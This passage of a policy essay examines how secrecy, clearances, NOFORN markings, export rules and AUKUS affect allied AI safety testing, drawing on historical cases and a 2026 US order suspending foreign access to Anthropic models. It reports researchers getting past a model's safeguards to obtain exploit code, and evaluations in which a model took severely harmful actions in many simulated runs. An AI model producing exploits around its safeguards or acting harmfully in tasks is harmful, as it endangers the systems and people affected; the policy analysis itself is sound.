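GCHQ kept these discoveries secret until 1997. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford independently reached the general idea and published it in 1976. In 1977 three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found essentially the same method that Cocks had.

Ellis defended the secrecy in *The History of Non-Secret Encryption*, which he wrote in 1987 and GCHQ released ten years later. He argued that most scientists want to publish first, but cryptography is most valuable when adversaries know as little about it as possible. That is a fair point about an agency's own codes, but GCHQ made little use of non-secret encryption, partly because computers were so slow. GCHQ had told the NSA about the idea, so the secret exchange between allies worked, yet open researchers and private companies turned the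 discovery into the encryption that protects online shopping and banking. Diffie and Hellman also proposed digital signatures, which don't appear in the papers GCHQ released.

Because of secrecy, public knowledge came about six years after Ellis's discovery and four years after Cocks's. GCHQ could reasonably consider the delay worthwhile, since public encryption makes eavesdropping harder. But the agency couldn't have made it last much longer. Ellis and the academics needed only a good idea, not secret data, and other people were likely to have the same idea eventually.

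### Studying a secret object by an open method

Britain and Norway's research on dismantling nuclear warheads is the closest precedent for allied work on a question that involves secrets. If a country promises to dismantle a warhead, inspectors from other countries will want proof. But Britain can't show a Norwegian inspector how a warhead is built, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids it to help other countries acquire nuclear weapons, and no British government would want to reveal the design even if the treaty allowed it.

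The two countries began working on this in 2007 and described the results in a joint paper for the treaty's 2010 review conference. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, they swapped roles. Norwegians played a nuclear-armed country that was dismantling a weapon, and Britons played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. The "weapon" was a mock-up containing radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium, so both sides could practise the whole process, including arguing about what the inspectors could see, without revealing any real secrets.

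Britain and Norway also designed a device called an information barrier. It measures radiation from a closed container, checks internally whether the measurement fits weapons plutonium, and shows only a green or red light. Britain has to be sure that the device can't leak a warhead's design, and Norway has to be sure that Britain hasn't rigged it to always show green. Building it together helped with both worries, because each side understood the parts.

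Because the real warheads stayed secret, a green light shows only that a container holds the right kind of plutonium, not that the plutonium is part of a real warhead. Norwegians could help invent the method, but they would still depend on British specialists to try it on an actual weapon.

The tests of the nuclear-risk classifier used a similar principle, as does the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose. All three suggest that if a project lets only a small, agreed answer cross the boundary, uncleared allies can do more on a secret subject than one might expect.

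### How AI differs from the historical cases

Governments controlled the secrets in all four historical cases. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union could open up fusion research because they owned the laboratories. No government can open up frontier AI in the same way, because companies hold the leading models. Even an unclassified test needs a company's permission if it involves an unreleased model or one without its usual safeguards. For example, the models in Hong and colleagues' trial ran without safety classifiers, and the team thanks staff at several AI companies for their help.

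Anyone with a good seismometer could record a Soviet nuclear test without Moscow's permission. An unreleased AI model produces no comparable signal for outsiders to measure, so allies who want to study it depend much more on its owner.

AI also moves faster. Outsiders took years to repeat GCHQ's discoveries, but GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos Preview on AISI's network attack test within about a month of Anthropic's announcement. If a government classifies the existence of a new AI capability, another company will often be about to reveal it. This speed also makes it harder to get clearances and approvals in time for the answer to matter.

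Researchers still shouldn't publish everything, because some AI findings are much easier to misuse than the historical ones. Vela Uniform published research that could have helped a country hide nuclear tests. In 1966 its scientists set off a small nuclear explosion in a large underground cavity and showed that the cavity greatly reduced the shaking. Only a country that already had nuclear weapons could use this result, whereas a criminal with a laptop could use a working attack on a common industrial controller the day it was published.

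The histories are also biased toward cases that became public. We know about GCHQ's discovery because the agency revealed it, and about the mistake over Soviet tests because academics won the argument. Any secret research that prevented a disaster may still be secret. The four cases show that open research can produce useful methods and catch serious mistakes on subjects that governments regard as sensitive, and that the secret part can be quite small. Because of the bias, they can't show that open research usually does better.

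### Which questions need secrecy, and why

The table below sorts some common types of AI question by the two reasons for secrecy. The sorting is a matter of judgement, and a question's place in the table can change. For instance, AISI's network attack would belong lower if AISI published the model's commands.

There is a good case for open research on the first group of questions and for classified work on the last. In the second group, cleared staff have to handle the data but can often pass on a grade or a warning. The third group is the most awkward because uncleared researchers can make a dangerous discovery before anyone has decided who may see it. For these questions, allies need an agreement about what to do with such a result more than they need clearances.

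| Reason for secrecy | Type of question | Needs secret data? | Produces dangerous findings? | What allies without clearances could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | How far can a model get through an attack on an invented network? | No | Not if the team publishes only scores and a general description | Nearly all of it, if they can use the model |
| Neither | Does AI help novices with harmless laboratory work? | No | Not with safe materials and separate tasks | All of it |
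| Neither | How could inspectors check what AI chips are doing? | Not to design the devices | Mostly no | Most of the design and early testing |
| Secret data only | How closely does a simulated power grid resemble a real one? | Yes | Not if the answer is only a grade | Build the simulation and improve it using the grades |
| Secret data only | Is a country hiding a data centre? | Usually | No, but the answer could expose a source | Study satellite images and other public evidence |
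| Secret data only | Do hostile groups lack the skills that a model provides? | Yes | No, but the answer could expose a source | Measure which skills the model provides |
| Dangerous findings only | Can a model break into a widely used industrial controller? | No | Yes | The research, with limits on who sees the result |
| Dangerous findings only | How can someone get past a model's safeguards? | No | Yes, until the company fixes the weakness | The research, with private reports to the company |
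| Both | What could an enemy build with stolen military or grid data? | Yes | Yes | Develop general methods on invented data |
| Both | Would a model give useful help with designing a nuclear weapon? | Yes | Yes | Build filters using warning signs that cleared specialists release |

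## How classification obstructs work between allies

Suppose American and British officials agree to compare the simulated power grid with secret surveys of real substations in both countries, and invite a Japanese team to join. Even if all three governments want the project to succeed, they have to give staff security clearances, accept one another's clearances, get each agency to release its information, connect their computers and obtain any export licences they need. They must also agree on what the Japanese team may see and what anyone may publish.

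Most of the evidence about these obstacles comes from interviews. *Improving U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Allies and Partners* (Byman, 2025), a report for the think tank CSIS, draws on more than 35 off-the-record interviews with American and allied officials and experts. *Beyond NOFORN* (Corbett and Danoy, 2022), a brief for the Atlantic Council, draws on interviews with former senior American intelligence officials and a workshop with American and British leaders. The National Academies' *Improving the Intelligence Community's Leveraging of the Full Science and Technology Ecosystem* (2022) also relies on interviews for much of its account of allies.

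Byman asked mainly about problems, but most of the people he spoke to also stressed that American sharing was valuable. He cites Corbett and Danoy several times, so the two reports aren't fully independent. Neither report covers AI research specifically, so we have to infer how far their findings about intelligence reports apply to a project like the grid comparison.

### Clearing the staff

In 2022, a National Academies committee put the wait for an American clearance at 18 months or more. By late 2024, the American vetting agency's own averages for Top Secret cases were closer to eight months. An AI company can still release two or three new models in that time, and the wait discourages some good researchers from applying.

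An ally may also have no way to clear the right people. Japan's secrecy law of 2013 covered defence, diplomacy, espionage and terrorism, and nearly everyone who held a clearance under it worked for the government. Japanese companies complained that foreign partners kept them out of meetings and joint projects because their staff lacked clearances the partners recognised.

In 2024 Japan's parliament passed the Act on the Protection and Utilization of Critical Economic Security Information, which took effect in May 2025. It allows the government to clear company staff to see sensitive information about infrastructure and supply chains. Investigators need the person's consent, and they look into criminal records, finances, drug use, drinking, mental health and the nationality of close family. A clearance lasts up to ten years, and anyone who leaks the information can go to prison for up to five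 years.

The law suits the grid project because a Japanese power engineer could now qualify to work on secret information about Japan's own network, though it doesn't oblige the US government to show her anything. Byman also found that Japan's five main intelligence agencies often don't share with one another, and that each has its own relationship with the United States. An American official who wanted to work with Japan might therefore have to make several arrangements.

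### Passing clearances between governments

The Five Eyes countries accept one another's standards for clearances, so a cleared British official doesn't need a second investigation by the Americans. But someone still has to tell the Americans that she is cleared. Corbett and Danoy say that officials forward this information by hand for each event, typically six weeks ahead, and that people quite often miss meetings because it hasn't arrived. They propose a shared database of everyone in the five countries who holds a clearance.

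The six-week figure comes from people who worked in the system describing normal practice, not from an average of records. If it is roughly right, the delay is a serious problem for AI testing, because the June 2026 order on cyber testing allows the US government only 30 days with a new model before other trusted partners receive it. A British tester who asked to join on the first day could still be waiting for her paperwork when the 30 days ran out.

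### Release decisions and the NOFORN default

Once allied staff are in the room, somebody has to decide what they may read. In the American system, the agency that produced a piece of information generally controls its release to foreigners. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), for example, builds many of its reports from material the CIA and the NSA collected, and it needs permission from each of them before it can show such a report to an ally.

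Under American guidance, agencies should answer routine requests within seven working days, but one American official told Byman that the process "can be a day, it can be a month". Corbett and Danoy write that DIA staff often needed weeks just to confirm that another agency had already shared a report with a Five Eyes partner, partly because a report's tracking number changed at each stage.

Many analysts avoid all this by marking their work NOFORN from the start. They are busy, often have little training in the release rules, and know that officials can be punished for sharing too much but almost never are for sharing too little. NOFORN markings also spread easily. Corbett and Danoy report that if an analyst considers NOFORN material while writing a report, the whole report becomes NOFORN, even if she uses none of it. In the grid project, an American who consulted one NOFORN survey could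 be unable to share any of her comparison with her British colleagues.

The NOFORN marking is sometimes plainly wrong. A foreign intelligence official told Byman that information his service had given to the Five Eyes was later marked NOFORN. Another had seen the label on information that wasn't classified. Corbett and Danoy both say they watched officials mark releasable reports NOFORN to make them look more important. Neither report includes a count of how often such mistakes happen.

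An agency can instead write a tearline for its allies. *US–Australia information sharing*, an opinion piece on the Australian defence website The Strategist, warns that officials who hold the full version find it hard to imagine what their counterparts will conclude from fragments. This difficulty would be especially damaging in research. If the British team thought the simulation was realistic and the Americans disagreed, the two teams might not be able to tell whether they had reasoned differently or read different documents.

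Agencies have reason to be cautious. Byman points out that China and Russia are much better at penetrating allied governments than terrorist groups were, and that each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. Agencies also know best what they would lose if a source were exposed. But after the attacks of September 2001, the United States brought its agencies together in joint centres so that they would share more with one another, and this made sharing with allies harder. A single agency could once let a cleared foreigner read something, but now all of them have a say, and the strictest tends to win. A project on AI and power grids could easily need information from the NSA, the Energy Department and the agency that protects civilian networks, so it would face the same problem.

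### Networks and secure rooms

Even when a document can be released to an ally, it can be hard to send, because governments and agencies built their secure networks separately and sometimes deliberately made them unable to communicate. Even on the main Five Eyes network for secret defence intelligence, the American and British versions don't fully match. Corbett and Danoy report that partners have trouble looking up one another's addresses, chatting and sending email. Testing an AI model together would be much harder, because the teams would need to run the same software and exchange large records of what the model did.

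How well allies are connected depends more on history than on how secret the material is. One Five Eyes official told Byman that sharing often works better at Top Secret than at Secret, because the signals intelligence agencies built their links decades ago. Japan can now receive some material quickly because an American secure network has a menu option to label information as releasable to Japan. But Japan has few terminals for sharing intelligence, because the United States allocates many of them through NATO.

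Building rules also make it harder for allies to work together. Allied officers who work inside American agencies often have to sit in a separate part of the office. At the Pentagon, unlike at DIA or the NSA, a cleared foreign official can't escort visitors from his own government. These are small annoyances, but they hinder the informal conversations in which researchers usually discover that they have misunderstood each other.

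American experts sometimes can't get to meetings abroad. Research managers told the National Academies committee that their Five Eyes partners felt less restricted in travelling abroad. American experts faced extensive paperwork and had little money for foreign trips.

The same committee found a classified arrangement that seems to work. Under a memorandum known as Square Dance, the Five Eyes countries do joint research and testing up to the Top Secret level, mainly on satellites and mapping. Members meet regularly, and those interested in a topic sign a project agreement. The American mapping agency had about two dozen such projects. The agency that runs America's spy satellites had a classified virtual laboratory where the five countries could share technology, and researchers could spend two or three years in a partner's laboratory.

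Square Dance is probably the best model for a classified AI project with allies, because it settles the terms of cooperation before a particular question comes up. But the committee learned about it from the people who run it, and gave no measure of what the projects achieved. The committee also described scientific cooperation among the Five Eyes in general as often ad hoc.

### Export licences and the AUKUS exemption

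ITAR can delay a project even after an agency has agreed to share its secrets. The National Academies committee found that these rules had hindered Five Eyes research. Without a special treaty, the rules didn't distinguish between allies and adversaries, and even a successful licence application could cause significant delay in a fast-moving field. The committee didn't say how long the delays were.

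AUKUS, the security pact that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced in 2021, is the best test of whether governments can fix this. Pillar I will supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Pillar II covers joint work on advanced technology, including AI and autonomy, cyber capabilities, quantum technology and undersea systems. According to a report from the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, AUKUS was at least the third attempt to loosen American export controls for Australia and the United Kingdom. Neither special trade treaties nor the two countries' admission to America's official defence industrial base had succeeded.

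Congress ordered an exemption, which took effect on 1 September 2024. It lets approved organisations in the United States, Britain and Australia exchange most defence goods, services and technical data, both classified and unclassified, without a licence (Federal Register, 2024). Organisations in Britain and Australia can also pass classified items to some employees who hold a second nationality. This removes one of the more awkward restrictions on individual researchers. Separate changes to the Commerce Department's rules removed many licence requirements for technology with civilian uses.

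The main limit on the exemption is the Excluded Technologies List, which sets out what still needs a licence. The State Department shortened its draft list after companies and others commented, and some of the cuts help AI research. It dropped an exclusion for source code and stopped excluding drone flight control systems on missile-control grounds. But it kept many classified electronic warfare and cryptography items on the list, and added some intelligence equipment because the technology for using NSA data in it needs case-by-case review. AI work that draws on signals intelligence might therefore gain little from the exemption.

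Defense One (2024) reported that Australia's government expected the American changes to remove licensing for 70 per cent of ITAR exports to Australia and 80 per cent of exports there under the Commerce Department's rules. More than 700 British and Australian organisations have since signed up. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the State Department found that the excluded list ruled out only 18 per cent of the licence requests the department received over three months.

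These are the best figures available on any of the obstacles, and they suggest that the exemption is broad. But they come from governments that want the reform to look successful. The 18 per cent figure also counts every request equally, so a request for a spare part counts as much as one for a new sensor, and it leaves out projects that companies never proposed because they expected a refusal.

### What Pillar II has achieved

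Some of Pillar II's earliest visible results were in AI. In April 2023, at Upavon in southern England, the three countries ran a mixed group of drones and ground vehicles that used AI to find and track military targets. They exchanged AI models and retrained them while the drones were in the air. Later that year, in Australia, they tested whether robotic vehicles could keep working under electronic attack.

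The trials showed that three governments can share working military AI. But they took place before the 2024 exemption, so they can't be used to judge whether it helped. Officials can often get a demonstration approved by giving it special attention, but they can't do that for hundreds of ordinary projects.

Progress since then has been slow. Britain's defence secretary, John Healey, admitted that "for too long in AUKUS, we talked too much and delivered too little". The partners did not name Pillar II's first "signature project" until May 2026. They will develop payloads, such as sensors and weapons, for uncrewed undersea vehicles, and expect the first to enter service from 2027.

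Squire Patton Boggs' *AUKUS announces its first Pillar II signature project* (2026) points out that the excluded list still contains classified payloads for uncrewed undersea vehicles, so the most sensitive work on the flagship project may need ordinary licences. The United States left the list unchanged in the final version of its rule, published in December 2025, and promised a review every year for five years, according to Hogan Lovells' *US Department of State issues Final Rule implementing AUKUS exemptions*. The Australian Submarine Agency's *AUKUS Defence Ministers’ meeting held in Singapore* records that the ministers who announced the project pledged "expeditious and practical steps" to narrow the list. At the start of June 2026, the United States had not published any change.

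Export Compliance Daily's *AUKUS/ITAR Reform May Be Losing Momentum, UK Parliament Hears* (2025) reports that Sophia Gaston of King's College London told the House of Commons Defence Committee that the three AUKUS countries still did not recognize each other's clearances and classifications. She said this was badly limiting the benefit of the ITAR reforms. Companies ran into these barriers even between their own offices in different AUKUS countries.

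Corbett and Danoy found that the Five Eyes accept one another's clearances. This may seem to contradict Gaston, but they were probably describing intelligence officials, while Gaston was talking about industry. The difference matters for AI because so much of the expertise is in companies.

The committee's own report in April 2026 reached a similar conclusion. According to a summary by Beyond the Vote (2026), the committee asked the British government to produce a plan within six months for recognising or transferring clearances between countries, and to consider a special AUKUS visa. So nearly two years after the licence exemption began, moving engineers across the Atlantic was often still harder than sharing their drawings.

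### Partners from a third country

Adding Japan to the grid project would make almost every step harder. The British team couldn't show its Japanese colleagues an American survey unless the Americans separately approved the release. Agencies also share less when they trust one member less than the others. Byman quotes the scholar Jennifer Sims, who argues that "the least trusted (most suspect) member" generally determines the quality of the exchange.

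Countries that each have an agreement to share classified information with the United States often don't have one with each other, so they have to send information through Washington. Japan and South Korea did this for years before signing an agreement in 2016 to share military intelligence about North Korea directly. Resentment over Japan's colonial rule has made that agreement's future uncertain, so American secrecy rules are only part of the reason allies struggle to share information.

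The AUKUS exemption doesn't solve this problem either, because it covers only the three members. If an Australian laboratory received American technology under the exemption and wanted to share it with one in Tokyo, someone would have to apply to the State Department for permission. A commenter on the draft rule asked for a standing permission to send unclassified items to other countries, and the department said only that it might consider one in the future.

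The three governments said in 2024 that they were considering Japan for some Pillar II projects. The Commons committee has since recommended pausing any expansion until the existing members make tangible progress. That is reasonable advice for a struggling programme, but it means Japan could have to wait even if it does everything asked of it.

The United States recently organised the Framework Intelligence Group to release less sensitive, Secret-level information to 14 countries, including Japan, France and Germany. If the substation surveys were Secret, this wider group might suit the project better than the Five Eyes, although South Korea isn't a member.

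### Limits on publication

A joint report generally needs approval from every government whose secrets it draws on, and any of them can insist on cuts. Even an otherwise harmless sentence can cause trouble if it reveals what an ally contributed.

Researchers outside government can't use Britain's review of AUKUS to learn what went wrong with Pillar II. Sir Stephen Lovegrove, a former national security adviser, submitted the classified report at the end of 2024, and the British government shared a version with Washington and Canberra. In May 2026 an MP asked about progress on a public, unclassified version. The minister's answer, on Parallel Parliament's *AUKUS* (2026), indicated that the government had decided not to publish one, to protect the confidentiality of what American and Australian contributors had said. That confidentiality may have made the contributors more candid.

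Planning an open version can avoid some of this. Corbett and Danoy recommend using more public sources, such as commercial satellite images, to support conclusions that agencies first reached by secret means. The grid teams could also plan their open report and its secret addendum from the beginning, because removing the secrets afterwards is much harder.

### The American and British nuclear partnership

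Britain's nuclear cooperation with the United States shows that secrecy can badly divide close allies, but that they can work well together in secret once the law allows it.

In 1941 British scientists concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible, and their findings helped persuade the United States to build one. American officials shared less as their own project overtook Britain's, until Churchill and Roosevelt restored cooperation in the Quebec Agreement of 1943. About two dozen scientists from Britain then went to work at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. In 1944 the two leaders agreed to continue full collaboration after the war.

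Two years later Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, often called the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon. It barred Americans from sharing information about nuclear weapons with any other country. Few members of Congress knew about the wartime agreements, because those were secret too. McMahon reportedly told Churchill years later that he would have acted differently if he had seen them.

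Under the McMahon Act, British scientists who had helped design the first bomb could no longer discuss it with their American colleagues. Britain secretly decided to build its own in January 1947, and Margaret Gowing's official history, *Independence and Deterrence* (1974), describes how much of the work it had to repeat. Britain tested a bomb in October 1952, seven years after the Americans. Money and materials were also short in postwar Britain, so it is hard to know how much of the delay the Act caused.

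American fears had some basis. In early 1950 Klaus Fuchs, whom Britain had sent to Los Alamos, confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. The American and British governments had been discussing closer cooperation, and his arrest ended any real chance of it for years.

By 1958 Britain had exploded a hydrogen bomb, and the Soviet launch of Sputnik had convinced the US government that it needed its allies' scientists. Congress amended the law to allow sharing weapon designs with an ally that had already made substantial progress on its own, which in practice meant Britain. The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement that July. It is still in force, and their weapons scientists have exchanged closely guarded secrets for more than six decades.

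So classification by itself didn't prevent deep cooperation. The 12-year break came from a law that made no exception for allies, and it ended when Congress wrote one. But Congress wrote the exception for a country that had shown it could build the weapons without American help. An ally with little AI expertise may find it hard to get into a secret American project, however trustworthy it is. Britain's AISI has expertise to offer in return for access, but most allies' institutes are smaller and newer.

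### Removing the obstacles without declassifying anything

Supporters of classified work can reasonably reply that almost none of the delay in the grid project helps protect the location of a vulnerable substation. Governments could keep every survey secret and still pass clearances through a shared database, connect their networks and exempt one another from licences.

Corbett and Danoy propose making "Releasable to FVEY", meaning the Five Eyes, the default marking, so that officials would have to justify using NOFORN. They would also treat Five Eyes officers like dual citizens while they are posted to American agencies, and set up a central office to clear documents for release. Byman adds a deadline after which some documents would automatically become releasable if nobody had objected. He accepts that more sharing will cause some leaks, possibly very damaging ones, but thinks the current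 caution probably does more harm. He can't prove this because, as he acknowledges, nobody can measure what allies would have done with information they never received.

Australia's defence intelligence agency already makes its finished reports releasable to the Five Eyes unless a very senior official approves a stricter marking, and Square Dance does something similar for research. The United States also shared far more with Ukraine and European allies after Russia's invasion in 2022, which shows that officials can relax the rules quickly when leaders insist.

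Permanent reforms have been much less successful. Corbett and Danoy noted in 2022 that the 9/11 Commission had criticised the same incentives nearly two decades earlier. In 2025 Byman found them still in place and repeated several of Corbett and Danoy's recommendations. His interviewees said that senior officials regularly order more sharing, but that the people who apply the markings carry on much as before.

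AUKUS has made more progress on licences than on anything else, probably because Congress could order one department to change one rule. Recognising clearances and changing the habit of marking documents NOFORN require many agencies in several countries to accept more risk, and no agency gets much credit for going first. The partners in a new AI project could avoid some of this difficulty by agreeing on release rules, a network and a list of cleared staff before the first test, as Square Dance does for satellites. But Square Dance is open only to the Five Eyes, so the Japanese engineer with her new clearance would need a different arrangement.

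## Unclassified work can also be closed to allies

Making the project unclassified might not solve the Japanese engineer's problem, because she would still need a model to test, and most of the best ones belong to American companies. In June 2026 the US government used export law to cut off all foreigners' access to two of them, although neither was secret.

### The export order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to some members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that use Anthropic's models to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

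According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to point out software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report, and on Friday 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had to suspend access for all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign staff.

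Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, sets out the two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

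It isn't clear that using a model counts as an export. The user gets answers but never receives the model's weights or code. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the department's new position "a considerable stretch", though it notes a possible defence, which is that a foreign laboratory can train its own model on large numbers of another model's answers, so access may eventually give away some of the technology. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but the order lasted only another week, so a court would have been little help to a researcher who had planned a test for that month.

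Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so on 12 June it switched off both models for everyone, Americans included. Its other models kept working. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reported that Fable 5 had come back around 18 or 19 June with nationality checks, but later withdrew the claim as unsubstantiated. Anthropic's own announcements mention no return before 1 July, when Fable 5 came back for users worldwide.

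The government relaxed the order in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations on an approved list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He could change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models.

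By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also made four commitments to the US government, none of which gives an allied institute anything. They were earlier access to important new models, quick warnings about ways around its safeguards, staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a common industry standard. Anthropic described these as a mixture of existing work and its own proposals, so it is unclear how far the government had insisted on them, though Lutnick's letter of 26 June cited a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases".

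### Who lost access

A British minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI had tested both models before their release (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). One peer said that the institute had found ways around the safeguards and that Anthropic had released the model regardless. The minister did not address that claim. She said the models were now unavailable worldwide, which presumably included AISI, though she did not say so. When Anthropic announced the repaired safeguards, it said CAISI had tested them and did not mention AISI. The order may therefore have kept AISI, one of the most experienced testers, from checking the repair.

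Foreign researchers in the United States lost access to Fable 5 along with their American colleagues. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, the order would have split their teams. On a grid project in Boston, for example, the Americans could have kept using the model while a British colleague on a visa had to stop. A green card would probably have protected her, because the order used the export rules' definition of a foreign person, which excludes permanent residents. Neither the 1985 policy on fundamental research nor the matching exclusion in export law would have helped, because both allow controls on the technology a team uses.

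From 26 June, access to Mythos 5 depended on a person's employer. A British engineer could use the model at an approved American utility but not at a British one. Anthropic said the approved organisations were American ones that operate or defend critical infrastructure. It was still negotiating with the government over its international partners when the order ended.

Allied cyber defenders therefore waited longest. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says that Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it within days. The EU's cybersecurity agency did not begin testing Mythos 5 until September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Axios reported that the shutdown stunted allies' cyber capabilities,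 but gave no examples. Defenders could still use Anthropic's older models, so it is hard to say how much protection they lost.

The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* says that Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House for an exemption, and that a source said there was "zero chance" of getting one. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* adds that American officials thought any relaxation would more likely apply globally. Both stories rely on The Telegraph's anonymous sources, so they count as one report. In the Lords, the minister said only that the government was in touch with the Americans and monitoring the situation. Fable 5 did come back for everyone at once, as the officials expected, but Mythos 5 did not.

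### Whether the order was a reasonable response

One peer gave the Lords a more charitable explanation. He said he understood that the US government had found a security flaw in a powerful model and acted urgently using the legislation it had. He saw "no sinister or hidden agenda", since American companies had lost access to the models too.

The dates fit this reading. Anthropic changed its safeguards and the government lifted the order, all in less than three weeks. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Mayer Brown doubts the legal theory but accepts that the fear of foreign military intelligence had some factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do. Anthropic itself had also drawn attention to the danger. *Anthropic disables Fable and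 Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who thought that a company that kept describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

The flaw looks minor, at least on Anthropic's evidence. The company found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in finding this, but it named the models, so others can try to repeat the test.

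Basing the restriction on nationality was also odd, because an American criminal could have used the Amazon technique as easily as a foreign one. Officials probably used export law because it was the quickest tool available. The executive order on cyber testing that President Trump had signed ten days earlier was voluntary, so it gave them no power to recall a model. That explanation makes the decision easier to defend, but it should worry allies more, because officials can use the same tool again. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". He also said that these letters don't necessarily go through the review by other departments that an ordinary licence application gets, so an ally might have no sympathetic official in the State Department to appeal to.

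A short emergency halt was probably reasonable, given what officials knew on 12 June. The 26 June decision is harder to justify as a response to a flaw. By then Lutnick had judged the safeguards adequate, and he let American infrastructure companies back in while allied ones that faced the same hackers had to wait.

### Mythos 5.1

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, two months after the order ended. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that the company had declined to give AISI the model for testing, although similar American organisations had it. British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. But Anthropic had told AISI that nobody else outside the United States had the model either, so the company had apparently not singled out the institute.

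Anthropic's reasons are still uncertain. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). A Russian-language summary of the Financial Times article, Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, says the company declined to comment. A week earlier, Anthropic had said it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. According to the same summary, some British officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to hold the model back, but they had no confirmation.

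The White House's request for American testing to come first makes their suspicion more plausible. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* treats it as fact. But AISI had tested Astra that same month and had tested Mythos 5 even though that model was restricted to selected American organisations, as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out. Either the policy was new or officials applied it unevenly.

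Anthropic may also have had a safety reason. In August it disclosed that it had paused some outside cyber evaluations after failures in its security controls. This could explain a delay in AISI's testing, but not why no other organisation outside the United States had the model.

In Anthropic's own assessment, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of simulated runs, down from roughly 80 per cent for Mythos 5. The missing test would have been useful because AISI is one of the few bodies that could have checked whether this large improvement is real.

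Britain has since recovered at least some of its access. On 12 October its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). He did not list all the models, so they may or may not include Mythos 5.1. NDTV Profit reports that Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles for getting ministers and technology executives talking. Few allies have a monarch who could help in this way. Narayan did not claim that the arrangement was permanent, and said that when a country relies on someone else's technology, "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any ...".

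### Dependence on American models

The order and the refusal took away the model that researchers wanted to study, but neither involved classification. The government did not declare Fable 5 secret or stop anyone from publishing research about it, and AISI's earlier results stayed online. A classified project would have had the same problem, because a cleared British team also needs a model to test. The events of 2026 are therefore poor evidence for doing more research in secret.

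They weaken the argument that unclassified institutions let allies join without asking an American official for permission. The argument still holds for research on public data or on older models that researchers already have. For example, TrojAI's data sets and the designs for checking AI chips would have been just as available on 13 June as the day before. But it doesn't apply when governments ask their most common question, how dangerous the newest American model is.

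American public computing would not remove the dependence either. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is meant to combine the Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data into one platform for AI research. The order requires the department to vet outside users and apply classification and export rules, and it does not guarantee allies any share of the computing. A Japanese laboratory might get access by working with an American national laboratory, but it would still need the American government's permission.

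The 2026 order is weak evidence of a settled policy. It covered two models from one company, Anthropic, which was already in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon. Kahn reports that some observers saw the order as another punishment. But OpenAI also limited its GPT-5.6 models at first to a small group of partners at the government's request, so the dispute can't explain everything.

### What allies could do about it

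Some of the proposed remedies are diplomatic. Chatham House wants middle powers, countries with influence but no frontier AI industry comparable to America's or China's, to cooperate on building AI with limited resources and on preparing for shared crises. Andy Burnham, who has since become Britain's prime minister, told the United Nations in September that Britain should be an "honest broker" and help draw up a single set of global principles and standards for frontier AI. He plans to make this the main focus of Britain's G20 presidency. Common standards and Britain's existing agreements with Canada and Australia would make it easier for allied institutes to compare results, but the institutes still could not share models that none of them has.

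G7 governments have also discussed a more direct response, a "trusted partners" scheme that would give chosen countries access to the most advanced models. Chatham House warns that the scheme would make other countries more afraid of being left behind. South Korea, which isn't in the G7, might be one of those countries.

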